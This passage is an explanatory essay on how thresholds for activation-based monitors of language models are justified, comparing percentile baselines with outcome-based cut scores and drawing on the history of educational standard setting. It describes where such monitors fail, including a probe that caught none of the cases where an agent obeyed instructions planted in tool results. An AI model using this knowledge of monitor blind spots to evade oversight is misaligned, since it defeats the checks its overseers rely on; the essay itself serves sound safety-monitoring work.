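# Norm-referenced and absolute thresholds for flagging concerning activations inside AI models

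## What it means to call an activation alarming

Activation monitoring means supervising a large language model by reading its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text. A monitor reduces those numbers to a single score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Google DeepMind built monitors to catch requests for help with cyberattacks and deployed them in its Gemini models (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Anthropic screened training transcripts of its Claude Mythos Preview model for activations at the 99th percentile.

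Whoever chooses the threshold has to justify it. A threshold is norm-referenced if the justification is that hardly any ordinary conversations score this high, and those conversations are its baseline population. It is absolute if the justification is that the model tends to do something harmful at such scores, or that a missed case would do more harm than a false alarm. Both ideas come from educational testing, where the usual word for an absolute reading is "criterion-referenced". The psychologist Robert Glaser argued in 1963 for reading a pupil's score against a body of skills instead of against other pupils' scores. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) applies this vocabulary to scales of AI capability, on the grounds that a population of models is a volatile reference point while AI is improving so fast.

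### From a message to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own activation, a list of several thousand numbers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect conversations where a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, using activations from layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. In one of its training examples, a user complains that negligence on a construction site is endangering everyone.

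A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a single direction $w$ in activation space, fitted to examples that people or other models have labelled. Its output for token $j$ is the projection $w \cdot x_j$, which is large when the activation $x_j$ has a large component along $w$.

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a very large set. The SAE trains without labels. Afterwards, researchers look at which texts activate a direction, or "feature", and name it accordingly, for instance "deception". The arithmetic is nearly the same, except that an SAE also adds an offset and usually sets negative values to zero.

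Suppose the message contains the words "This endangers us", one token each, with projections of 0.2, 3.4 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) The monitor needs one score for the whole text, and the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues define takes the average:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j = \frac{0.2+3.4+0.9}{3} = 1.5$$

Other designs take the maximum, here 3.4. The choice matters more in a long document, where an average can hide one bad passage and a maximum gives harmless text many chances to produce one high-scoring token. The designer also has to choose the alarm unit, which is whether alarms are counted per token, message, conversation or whole task.

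The probe then adds a constant $b$ to $f$, maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, and compares that value with the threshold $\tau$. If $\sigma(f+b) > \tau$, the system can intervene instead of continuing with the answer. Since the sigmoid preserves order, a threshold on its output is equivalent to some threshold on $f$.

Raw scores like 1.5 are hard to interpret, so researchers often restate them in standard deviations from the mean of harmless text. They estimate the mean and standard deviation from a calibration set, a sample from the baseline population. If harmless conversations average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the construction-site message is $(1.5-0.45)/0.5 = 2.1$ standard deviations above the mean.

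### Counting right and wrong alarms

The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained detects 43% of high-stakes cases at a threshold that also flags 1% of the rest. Treat "high-stakes" as the concerning class, and imagine 10,000 conversations of which 100 belong to it:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 43 | 57 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 142 | 9,858 | 10,000 |

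The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of concerning cases that it flags, 43 out of 100. The base rate is the share of all cases that are concerning, also 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 43 out of 142, or about 30%.

The mix of traffic heavily affects precision, which is computed down a column of the table, but not FPR or TPR, which are each computed within one row. McKenzie and colleagues used evenly balanced test sets, and at that base rate the same FPR and TPR would give a precision of about 98%.

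One popular measure is missing, because nobody could compute it from this table. AUROC, the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve, is the probability that a random concerning case scores above a random harmless one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

where $S^+$ is the score of a concerning case and $S^-$ that of a harmless one. Coin-flipping gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. There is no threshold anywhere in the formula, whereas the table only exists once somebody has picked one.

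That omission can hide a complete failure. Gao tested whether a probe could predict when an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in the tool results it reads. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases and calls the sample insufficient, but if the cases are independent, the true detection rate is still below about 8% with 95% confidence. The monitor would be useless to an operator at that threshold, though some of the gap between its AUROC and its detection rate may arise because the AUROC is calculated over single attempts, while the false-alarm limit applies to tasks of ten attempts each.

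### Two readings of one score

The earlier message scored 2.1 standard deviations (SD) above the benign mean. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, 98.2% of them are lower, so the norm-referenced reading is that the message scored higher than about 98% of ordinary traffic.

The assumption of a normal curve matters a good deal. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, Cantelli's inequality allows up to $1/(1+2.1^2)$, or 18%, of cases to lie at least 2.1 SD above the mean. Real activations do depart from the normal curve. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured two directions inside Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, one for how harmful a request looks and one for refusal, on 10,000 benign prompts from real chatbot users. On the harm direction, the 99th percentile was +2.11 SD, fairly close to the +2.33 expected under a normal curve.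 On the refusal direction, it was +3.44 SD. A normal curve would put about 3 of the 10,000 prompts above that level, but Karne found 100. It is safer to count the baseline scores directly than to assume they follow a normal curve.

An absolute reading of the same score would be "at this level the model does X in a stated share of cases". This requires a different kind of evidence, because someone has to observe what the model did. Karne also collected this evidence, writing each of 647 harmful requests in three versions that differ only in how openly they state the aim, and sampling eight responses to each version. A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied.

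Karne's figures imply that, among requests above the +2.1 SD cut on the harm direction, the model refused about 71% of the most indirect versions, 96% of the plainly worded ones and 99.6% of the bluntest. It therefore answered roughly 29%, 4% and 0.4% of the harmful requests that raised an alarm. The figures for the bluntest requests are somewhat uncertain because the model answered only 12 of them in total. The cut was the same for all three wordings, set at the 99th percentile of the same benign prompts.

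Danger can also begin below the threshold. In this experiment, the harmful requests that the model answered averaged between +1.2 and +1.5 SD, which is below the threshold, and most of the harm happened at scores that a 99th-percentile rule would not flag.

So the percentile does not determine the behaviour, and the arithmetic makes it plain why. Write $\pi$ for the base rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

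Setting a threshold at a percentile of harmless traffic fixes only the FPR in this expression. If the probe in the table had caught 5 concerning conversations instead of 43, its threshold would still be the 99th percentile of harmless traffic, but its precision would be 5% instead of 30%.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a score's percentile can change while the rate of harmful help above that score stays the same. Suppose an operator finds that the model gives harmful help in three out of ten conversations scoring above 1.5 on the raw scale, and that 1.5 is the 98th percentile of harmless traffic. Harmless traffic then quadruples, and all the added conversations are small talk scoring near zero. A score of 1.5 is now at the 99.5th percentile, but the model still gives harmful help in three out of ten conversations above it, because none of the added conversations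 score that high.

The same is true of school tests. In ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), James Popham, an education researcher at UCLA, describes a pupil who spells 90% of a set of hard words correctly. That pupil could be at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how the comparison group did.

Absolute readings are also ambiguous, because "at this level" can mean cases scoring close to 2.1 or every case above 2.1, including those at 6. Karne's shares cover every case above 2.1. They describe what an operator finds when reviewing all the alarms, but give little information about a message that scored barely above 2.1.

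### What makes a threshold norm-referenced

Whether a threshold is norm-referenced or absolute depends on how its value is justified. Updating that value as traffic changes is maintenance and doesn't determine which kind of threshold it is.

Suppose an operator computes the 99th percentile of benign scores once, gets +2.11 SD, and writes that into a configuration file as a fixed threshold. The threshold is still norm-referenced, because its only justification is that 1% of benign prompts scored higher, and that percentage can change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) documents this for monitors whose underlying model receives a routine update. The false positive rate at the frozen threshold shifts, while AUROC hardly changes.

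A threshold can stay fixed for decades and still be norm-referenced. One example from paediatrics is the set of body-mass-index charts that the CDC, the US public-health agency, published in 2000. For most children, the charts use data from 1963 to 1980, and obesity has become more common since then. A child on the 97th-percentile line is heavier for their height than 97% of the children in that older data, rather than 97% of children today.

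An absolute threshold can change while its justification stays the same. For example, an operator who wants at least 30% of alarms to be correct will have to adjust the threshold as reviewers label more cases or as the base rate changes.

A third possibility is a threshold with neither justification. An example is "alert when the activation exceeds 5" when nobody has checked how often harmless text exceeds 5 or what the model does when it happens. Default thresholds can easily be of this kind. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested probes for planted instructions on six open models. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged 41–80% of conversations that contained no planted instruction. Adding better-matched harmless examples to the training data reduced this to 4–27%, so the default threshold did not correspond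 to a fixed false-alarm rate.

An output of 0.5 is a harder case because it looks like a probability, and so like an absolute measure of how likely the conversation is to be concerning. That reading is correct only if about half of the cases scoring 0.5 are concerning. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe was imperfectly calibrated. They used a norm-referenced rule to select uncertain cases for a larger model, choosing those nearest the median score instead of those nearest 0.5.

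A practical way to distinguish norm-referenced from absolute thresholds is by the evidence that would show them to be wrong. A norm-referenced threshold is wrong if far more than the intended share of a fresh baseline sample scores above it. Evidence against an absolute threshold would be labelled outcomes that don't match the stated share, or errors whose consequences differ from those assumed. If neither kind of evidence could count against a threshold, it has no justification.

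Both justifications can apply to the same number. Popham insists that only the interpretation of a score, never the test itself, is norm- or criterion-referenced. Popham's example is a school district that builds a mathematics test to measure mastery of three skills and some years later adds tables of percentiles without changing the test. Karne's +2.11 SD likewise corresponds to a percentile of benign prompts and, once the responses are labeled, to a threshold with known shares of refusals above it.

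The word "criterion" can also cause confusion because it sounds like it means the pass mark. Shepard (1980), in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, recounts that testing specialists took it to mean that for years, before most of them settled on the domain being measured, such as the spelling words or the mathematical skill. The older sense has not disappeared. Huitt (1996), in *Measurement and evaluation*, still describes comparison with "a preset standard", while the glossary of the NCME, the US National Council on Measurement in Education, defines the criterion-referenced reading by a domain and lists comparison with a cut score (the testing term for a threshold) as one example of it.

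For a monitor, the domain is the behaviour that the score is supposed to indicate, such as giving usable help with a harmful request. Describing that behaviour comes before setting a threshold, which is a separate decision about how much of it is too much. Shepard notes that some uses of a test need no cut score at all, and a monitor could likewise report that "requests with scores like this one got a harmful answer in a quarter of cases" and leave the decision to a reviewer. Without a described domain, even a well-calibrated score is easy to misread. The construction-site message is high-stakes by McKenzie and colleagues' definition, and so is an ordinary request for medical advice. A high score from their probe indicates that the answer may have serious consequences, but it is not evidence that the user or the model is doing anything wrong.

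## The dispute in testing over relative and absolute scores

Robert Glaser's idea of interpreting a score against a described body of skills grew out of a practical difficulty with ranking. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and interpreted each score by comparing it with those of earlier trainees. As Popham recounts for ASCD, this suited the armed forces, which wanted the best candidates for a limited number of places. After the war, Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which pupils work through material in small steps and have to get each step right before going on. Developers kept revising the materials until nearly every pupil reached the objective. Ranking then became useless, because almost everyone scored close to 100% and the remaining differences hardly mattered.

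Glaser's 1963 article went beyond that special case. Even when scores are well spread out, a rank does not show what a pupil can do. Someone at the 90th percentile of a weak class may be unable to do long division. Glaser proposed a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance, with specific tasks attached to each level, so that a score would indicate which tasks the pupil could perform. *Examining Operational Measures of Performance and Developing Methods for Determining Competency Levels* (Fotouhi, Mosher and McCloy, 1992), a literature review for the US Air Force, later took this approach for similar reasons. Fotouhi and colleagues wanted scores that showed how much of a job an airman could do, which a ranking could not provide.

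Glaser was right that a rank alone doesn't show what a pupil can do, but a rank in a familiar group can still be informative. A teacher who knows what a typical fourteen-year-old can read learns something from hearing that a pupil reads at that level. Most absolute scores don't show exactly what a pupil can do either. James Popham and T. R. Husek argued in 1969 that they do so only in an ideal case, where everyone with the same score answered the same items correctly. According to Charles Dziuban and Kenneth Vickery's 1973 review for ASCD, the items are usually a sample from a larger pool, and the score doesn't show which ones the pupil missed.

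### Item statistics when everybody passes

Popham and Husek are better known for arguing that a test item can be useful even if it doesn't produce variation in scores. Test developers traditionally keep an item if the pupils who answer it correctly also tend to do well on the rest of the test. A developer following this rule would discard an item that everyone answers correctly, because it can't separate strong pupils from weak ones, even though it might test exactly what the course set out to teach.

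Reliability has the same problem. The classical definition is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of pupils' true scores and $\sigma_E$ is that of the measurement error. Suppose $\sigma_E$ is 3 points. Before the course, $\sigma_T$ is 10, so reliability is 100/109, or 0.92. Good teaching then brings everyone to nearly the same level, and $\sigma_T$ falls to 2. Reliability drops to 4/13, or 0.31, even though the test measures each pupil as precisely as before.

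There was some evidence that the dispute mattered in practice. Dziuban and Vickery describe a 1966 comparison in which Richard Cox and Julie Vargas ranked test items both by a conventional norm-referenced index and by how much more often pupils answered them correctly after teaching than before. The two rankings agreed only weakly, so a test developer using the conventional index would have discarded some items that were good at detecting what pupils had learned.

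Variability in scores still matters, though Popham and Husek called it irrelevant. If everyone answers an item correctly, the teaching may have worked or the item may be trivial, and nobody can tell which without finding people who get it wrong. Cox and Vargas found them by testing pupils before the course. New formulas don't remove this difficulty. In 1972, Samuel Livingston proposed a reliability coefficient for criterion-referenced tests that generally came out higher than the traditional one. Chester Harris replied that the higher value did not imply that the test had a smaller measurement error or better identified who was below the pass mark.

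### How a panel chooses a pass mark

Neither of these arguments requires a pass mark. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, traces the idea of a pass mark to Robert Mager's 1962 manual, which told teachers to state a minimum acceptable performance for every objective, such as spelling at least 80% of the words in a test correctly. Popham and Husek then built the pass mark into their definition of a "criterion", which contributed to the confusion over that word and meant that somebody had to choose the number.

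The most widely used method comes from a 1971 book chapter by the psychometrician William Angoff, where it takes up a footnote. In its usual modern form, it works like this:

1. The testing body recruits judges who know the subject and the people who take the exam.
2. The judges discuss what a borderline candidate is like, meaning someone who only just deserves to pass.
3. For every item, each judge estimates how many out of 100 borderline candidates would answer correctly.
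4. The judges look at one another's estimates, and often at how many real candidates got each item right, and then revise their own.
5. The organiser adds up each judge's probabilities, which gives the score that the judge expects from a borderline candidate, and averages these sums over the panel.

*Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) gives an example with 13 judges and ten items. The table shows the second-round estimates of the most lenient judge, the strictest judge and the whole panel.

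| Item | Most lenient judge (%) | Strictest judge (%) | Panel average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 90 | 88.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 75.4 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | 72.3 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 | 72.3 |
| 6 | 50 | 90 | 70.0 |
| 7 | 50 | 80 | 70.8 |
| 8 | 70 | 80 | 71.5 |
| 9 | 60 | 80 | 70.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 66.9 |
| Expected score out of 10 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 7.4 |

A candidate can't get 7.4 items right, so the pass mark is rounded up to 8. The judges' individual pass marks ranged from 57% to 82% at first and from 63% to 79% at the end. The panel's average rose only from 72.6% to 73.8%.

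If these judges were a random sample and worked independently, the standard error of their average would be only about 1.3 percentage points. Cizek warns that panels often violate those conditions, and judges who have seen one another's estimates are not independent. Even if the conditions held, a small standard error would show only that a similar panel would choose a similar number, not that competence begins at 74%.

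The method also depends on judges being able to imagine a borderline candidate. In a 1993 National Academy of Education report on how a US national assessment had used the method, Glaser, Shepard and their colleagues doubted that judges could form this abstraction and keep it in mind throughout the exercise. They called the method "fundamentally flawed". Cizek noted three years later that researchers had done little to test these claims, and he expected the method to remain in wide use.

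### Do norms lurk behind every criterion?

Step 4 brings other people's performance into what should be an absolute judgement. Some specialists therefore object to showing judges this information. Angoff argued in 1974 that norms influence every criterion anyway, because people judge what is acceptable by what is usual.

Shepard also argued in 1980 that standards depend partly on how other people perform. Nobody would have considered Einstein a genius if everyone had worked out the theory of relativity, and the minimum for a physician depends partly on what other physicians have learned. In a 1976 conference paper, *Setting Standards and Living with Them*, Shepard had already recommended giving judges representative data, since they would otherwise rely on their own experience, which might be with unusual students.

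Panels that ignored such data sometimes set standards that other evidence of competence suggested were too high. Michigan set "minimal" objectives in reading and mathematics, and no district in the state attained some of them, even though several districts routinely did very well on traditional tests. Shepard also cites expert committees that often set levels that would have failed more than half the candidates, all of whom had finished accredited programmes and supervised field work.

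A third case is Georgia's teacher certification exam. The state set the pass mark at the minimum knowledge it would accept in a teacher, then lowered it by three standard errors of measurement to be safe. Even then, too few candidates passed to fill its vacancies, so the state replaced the standard with one that would produce roughly the number of teachers it wanted. This case is less convincing because a shortage of teachers doesn't show that the failed candidates were competent.

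Angoff's claim is too broad in two respects. Shepard accepts that describing performance requires no comparison, since a pupil can spell 90% of the words on a list whatever anyone else can do. Norms become relevant when somebody decides that 90% is enough. Even then, a standard can come from norms but be justified on other grounds. Shepard's example of a standard that everyone would accept is that all physicians should be able to recognise and treat shock. People may well expect this because most physicians can do it. But if a survey found that half of them could not, the sensible response would be to retrain them rather than lower the standard, because patients die of untreated shock. Angoff was right about cases where no such consequence is known, because the only reason for the standard may then be that most people meet it.

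### Glass's case against cut scores

Gene Glass, a statistician and education researcher at the University of Colorado, thought that giving judges better information would not solve the problem. In a monograph that became a much-debated journal article in 1978, he examined six ways of choosing a cut score and found an arbitrary step in each. He did not object to describing what a test covers, and he found Glaser's original idea compelling.

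Some educators started from 100% and subtracted an allowance for slips, but one might subtract 5% and another 20%. Others could borrow the pass mark from a licensing exam, but that doesn't explain how the licensing board chose it. Methods like Angoff's rely on the idea of a minimally competent person, which Glass compared to the "minimal lethal dose" in toxicology. This was supposedly a dose just large enough to kill all or most animals of a species, when slightly less would kill none. Toxicologists had abandoned the concept in the 1920s because no such dose exists.

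Decision theory looks more promising, because it derives the cut score from the cost of mistakes. For a cut score $C$, Glass writes the quantity to minimise as

$$f(C) = \frac{\alpha P_A + \beta P_D}{P_B + P_C}$$

where $P_A$ is the share of people who fail the test but would have succeeded at what it predicts, $P_D$ is the share who pass but would not have succeeded, and $P_B$ and $P_C$ are the shares whom the test classifies correctly. The costs of the two mistakes are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Once somebody has chosen them, finding the best cut score is routine mathematics. Glass's objection was that people would choose very different values, so the arbitrary step only comes later.

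This objection is weaker than the others. The people responsible should be arguing about how bad one mistake is compared with the other, and the formula makes that judgment explicit. They may not need to agree. Shepard suggests trying several plausible ratios, such as 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, and seeing how the pass rate changes. If it barely changes, the disagreement matters little in practice.

Glass had a stronger argument about the difficulty of individual items. One reading test asked second-graders to pick out a spoken word from three printed ones, and two of its items tested the same narrow skill, recognising the sound spelled "ir". When the word was "girl", 88% answered correctly, but only 56% did when it was "firm". A standard of eight correct out of ten would therefore be much harder to meet with items like "firm". The meaning of a seemingly absolute percentage depends on choices that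 the item writer made without thinking about the standard.

### How far the methods disagree

Glass's most striking evidence was an experiment that Andrew and Hecht published in 1976. Eight judges used two methods to set a pass mark for the same 180-question professional exam. With Robert Ebel's method, they sorted the questions by difficulty and relevance and estimated how a borderline candidate would do in each category. With Leo Nedelsky's method, they crossed out the answers that such a candidate would recognise as wrong and assumed the candidate would guess randomly among the rest. Ebel's method gave a pass mark of 69% and Nedelsky's 46%.

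Glass calculated that 7% of candidates would pass under the higher standard and 63% under the lower one. These estimates assume an average score of 50%, which seems low for people about to enter a profession. If candidates averaged 70% with the same spread, about 53% and 97% would pass, which is a smaller gap but still a large one for anyone taking the exam.

Part of the difference arises because Nedelsky's method allows no probability between 50% and 100%. A candidate who can rule out all the wrong answers has a 100% chance of success, and one who is left with two options has a 50% chance. Shepard suggests that judges are reluctant to commit to 100% and so end up at 50% for questions that they might otherwise have rated at 80%. This part of the difference could arise even if the judges in the experiment had not changed their minds about competence.

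In 1989, the measurement researcher Richard Jaeger compiled results from 12 studies and 32 exams to see whether such disagreement was common. Each exam had cut scores from more than one method, and Jaeger divided the highest by the lowest. The median ratio was about 1.5, according to *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures* (Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos, 1998). At that ratio, passing a 100-question exam could require 48 correct answers under one method and 72 under another.

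A ratio of highest to lowest can never be less than 1, so it exaggerates how much the methods differ. Two panels using the same method might set cut scores of 50 and 60 by chance, and the ratio would be 1.2 whichever panel was stricter. Jaeger's ratios also mixed different pairs of methods. Bontempo and colleagues therefore collected more than ninety comparisons from ten articles and measured how far each method's cut score was from Angoff's. When they assumed that each method differed from Angoff's by the same amount in every study, Nedelsky's method was more lenient and two others were stricter. When they allowed the difference to vary between studies, only Jaeger's method still differed significantly from Angoff's. The differences varied at least as much within a method as between methods.

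This result is also a problem for cut scores. An exam board could correct for one method always being 10 points more lenient than another, but not for a difference that changes from one study to the next. Bontempo and colleagues had few studies and low statistical power, and the studies differed in their exams, judges and instructions, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from the methods.

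The disagreement affected real candidates. Shepard cites a surgery exam that 23% of candidates would fail under Nedelsky's method and 46% under a variant of Ebel's. In landscape architecture, an examining committee switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's to get higher pass rates. Ronald Hambleton, another measurement specialist, defended the discrepancies, arguing that different methods define mastery differently. Shepard replied that the people using the results see only the word "mastery" and cannot tell which definition was used.

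### Whether comparison is safer

Glass proposed judging changes in scores instead of their absolute levels. A teacher may be unable to say whether a reading score is good enough, but can easily say that a rise is good and a fall is bad.

Glass's example was a Florida school district that in 1975 wanted to reduce the number of pupils it classified as "mentally retarded", the term then in use. Its definition, an IQ below 75, covered about 10% of pupils. Officials replaced this with a national definition that combined several cut scores, apparently without checking how many pupils would meet all of them, and very few did. When school started in September, ordinary classes filled up with pupils whom their teachers had no training to help, and within about a month the district went back to the old rule. Glass would have reduced the share to 7% or 8%, seen what happened, and continued from there.

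That is good advice about how to change a rule, but it doesn't establish whether 8% is the right share. Moving from 10% to 12% would be equally cautious. To find out which direction was better, the district would have to learn how the reclassified pupils did, which is evidence about outcomes rather than ranks. Glass admits at the end of the monograph that somebody still has to decide how large a decline is tolerable, which is again a cut score, but he thought people would agree about this more easily.

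Shepard's work has evidence for both sides. The first results of a US national assessment attracted little interest because most readers couldn't tell whether the percentages were good or bad. When science scores fell in the next round, and changes in objectives or curriculum couldn't explain the drop, everyone understood the result. But relative standards would let incompetent doctors pass if they were in a weak class. Comparing results with past ones has the same weakness if the past results were already unacceptable.

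### Judgement without caprice

Popham replied to Glass that "arbitrary" has two meanings. A cut score is arbitrary in that somebody has to choose it, but the choice can still be careful and open to criticism. Shepard describes this as the most widely adopted reply to Glass. According to Fotouhi and colleagues, James Block added that even the early methods had some logic and that later ones had tried to improve on it.

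Cizek compares setting a standard to due process in law, where following proper rules makes a decision legitimate even though there is no correct answer to check it against. Professional standards also moved toward emphasizing proper procedure. The rules that appear in NCME's *Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* require testing bodies to document how and why they chose a cut score and, where feasible, to base it on data about how scores relate to relevant outcomes.

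This answers the charge that cut scores are capricious, but some of Glass's criticism still holds. Careful panels still disagree, and good procedure doesn't help candidates close to the cut score. Shepard points out that people just above and just below it are practically indistinguishable, because competence is continuous and the division is artificial. A better test would narrow the range of scores where classification is doubtful, but wouldn't eliminate it.

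Hambleton, Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven also argued that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard accepted this only if somebody will make the pass-or-fail decision anyway and the standard's benefits outweigh the harm from its mistakes. Medical licensing probably meets the first condition, since someone has to decide who may practise. Judging a school programme requires no such decision, and the average or quartiles of pupils' scores give more information than the share who passed. For licensing, Shepard recommended considering content and expected pass rates together, an approach the Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee had turned into a formal compromise.

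Popham reviewed the movement for ASCD in 2014, in an article whose title asked whether half a century had been wasted. Popham concluded that the distinction between relative and absolute interpretation remained important, but that educators had often applied it badly. They defined domains either so narrowly that teachers had hundreds of separate objectives, or so broadly that results didn't help teachers decide what to teach. Some descriptions of a single domain ran to five single-spaced pages, and teachers didn't read them. Popham thought these problems could be fixed. The article contains no data on whether pupils learned more where schools used such tests, although Shepard had called for research on that question in 1980.

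### From exam scores to activation scores

The main case for ranking also applies to activation monitors. *Popham on the Types of Test*, a 2011 textbook extract, recommends ranking to teachers only when places are limited, such as when only five pupils can join a mathematics programme. A team that can review fifty conversations a day has the same reason to choose the fifty with the highest scores, though their rank is not evidence that any of them is harmful.

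Glaser's observation about uniform scores also applies to monitors. If an operator recomputes the 99th percentile every day, the monitor always flags 1% of conversations, whether the model does nothing wrong or misbehaves in most of them.

Popham's point about the breadth of a domain also applies to flagging activations. The "high-stakes" category of McKenzie and colleagues is so broad that a high score gives a reviewer little idea of what to do. Separate alarms for each of thousands of SAE features would be too narrow.

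The analogy fails because test scores and activation scores are made up of different things. In a spelling test, experts can agree on a list of 250 words, and a pupil who spells a sample of them is exercising the skill itself. An Angoff judge can read each question and imagine someone trying to answer it. Nobody can look at several thousand activation values and estimate how often a borderline harmful request would produce them. Judges could instead sort whole conversations into two groups and compare their scores, as in education's contrasting-groups method.

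A probe direction also has no written content to inspect. Researchers find it by contrasting examples that have a property with examples that don't, so it depends on both sets. Kale and Vishwanath found this when they changed the harmless examples. In this respect, a probe is more like the vocational questionnaires that Glass mentions, which psychologists validated by checking what jobs people later took. The meaning of a high score depends entirely on how well it predicts those jobs.

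The units are a further difference. Eight correct answers out of ten means the same thing whoever marks the test. For a linear probe, a developer could replace the direction $w$ with $2w$, and every raw score would double:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (2w)\cdot x_j = 2f$$

The construction-site message would then score 3.0 instead of 1.5, and a threshold of 3.0 would flag the same conversations that 1.5 did. Restating scores in standard deviations removes the factor of 2, because the mean and standard deviation of the harmless conversations also double. But those conversations are a baseline, so "2.1 standard deviations above the mean" is already a relative score. Unlike a raw exam score, which has some absolute meaning because of the exam's content, a raw probe score has none until somebody compares it with other scores or with what the model did.

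Developers can base a threshold on outcomes much more easily than schools can, at least for behaviour they can safely provoke and recognise. Glass complained that nobody could relate a level of exam performance to success in a job or in life, and a school can observe each pupil's adult life only once. Karne could send the same request to a model eight times and count the harmful answers. Developers must still choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because no experiment can determine how many harmless conversations are worth interrupting to stop one harmful answer. For behaviour too rare or too dangerous to provoke, they have little more evidence than an Angoff panel has when it imagines a borderline candidate.

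## Setting a threshold from a baseline

A developer who has no evidence about outcomes can still set a threshold using harmless cases alone. The developer decides what share α of harmless cases the monitor may flag, scores a calibration set, and picks the threshold that only that share of it exceeds. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, applied this rule to detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content that it would otherwise refuse. In symbols, the rule is

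$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big), \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) > \tau_\alpha$$

where $C$ is the calibration set, $s(x)$ is the score of case $x$, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile, the value that a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores do not exceed. For α = 1%, this is the 99th percentile.

One of Tehabsim and colleagues' calibration sets contained 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of curated instructions. At a limit of 5%, ten of these prompts may score above the threshold, so the threshold is the 11th-highest score. At 1%, two may score above it, so the threshold is the third-highest score. The researchers used 5% to compare their results with earlier work and 1% as the stricter setting for deployment.

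The rule flags only scores above the threshold, not scores equal to it. This matters for SAE features, which are often zero on most texts. Suppose a feature activates in 0.5% of calibration transcripts and is zero in the others. Its 99th percentile is then zero, so a rule that also flagged scores equal to the threshold would flag every transcript instead of 0.5% of them. Gao found this looser rule in the saved records of one experiment and corrected it. The correction changed no alarms because no test score equaled a threshold.

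### Thresholds in standard deviations

Many monitors use a shortcut. They estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the harmless scores and set

$$\tau = \mu + z\sigma$$

where $z$ comes from the normal curve, for example 2.33 for a limit of 1%. If harmless scores have heavier tails than the normal curve, as they did on Karne's refusal direction, this threshold flags too many of them.

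The size of the error depends on the limit. The Laplace distribution is a convenient example because it is symmetrical like the normal curve but has heavier tails, and the share of cases more than $k$ standard deviations above its mean is exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-k\sqrt{2}}$. If harmless scores followed it, the shortcut would give these results:

| Intended share flagged | Threshold (SD above mean) | Actual share flagged |
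|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.63% |

At a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the shortcut would produce six times as many false alarms as planned, but an operator who checked it only at 5% would find nothing wrong.

Heavy tails can also make the threshold too high, because extreme scores inflate the standard deviation. For example, suppose that 199 of 200 harmless conversations have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the last, a long crime story, scores 40. Without the story, the 1% threshold would be about 2.3. Including it raises the mean to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 3.0, so the threshold becomes 7.2, and the monitor misses every harmful conversation that scores between 2.3 and 7.2. A quantile threshold would barely change, since the story counts as one high score however high it is.

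The shortcut's main advantage is that it gives a threshold when data are scarce. Two hundred scores are too few to find the 99.9th percentile by counting, but a normal curve puts it 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. That figure depends entirely on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed, which so few scores can't confirm that far into the tail. Gao therefore doesn't extrapolate, and sets no threshold when there are too few harmless cases.

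### The Mythos Preview pipeline

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a quantile rule used as part of a larger monitoring process. Anthropic released the model to a limited group of partners in April 2026 because it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The monitoring took place before release, during reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well.

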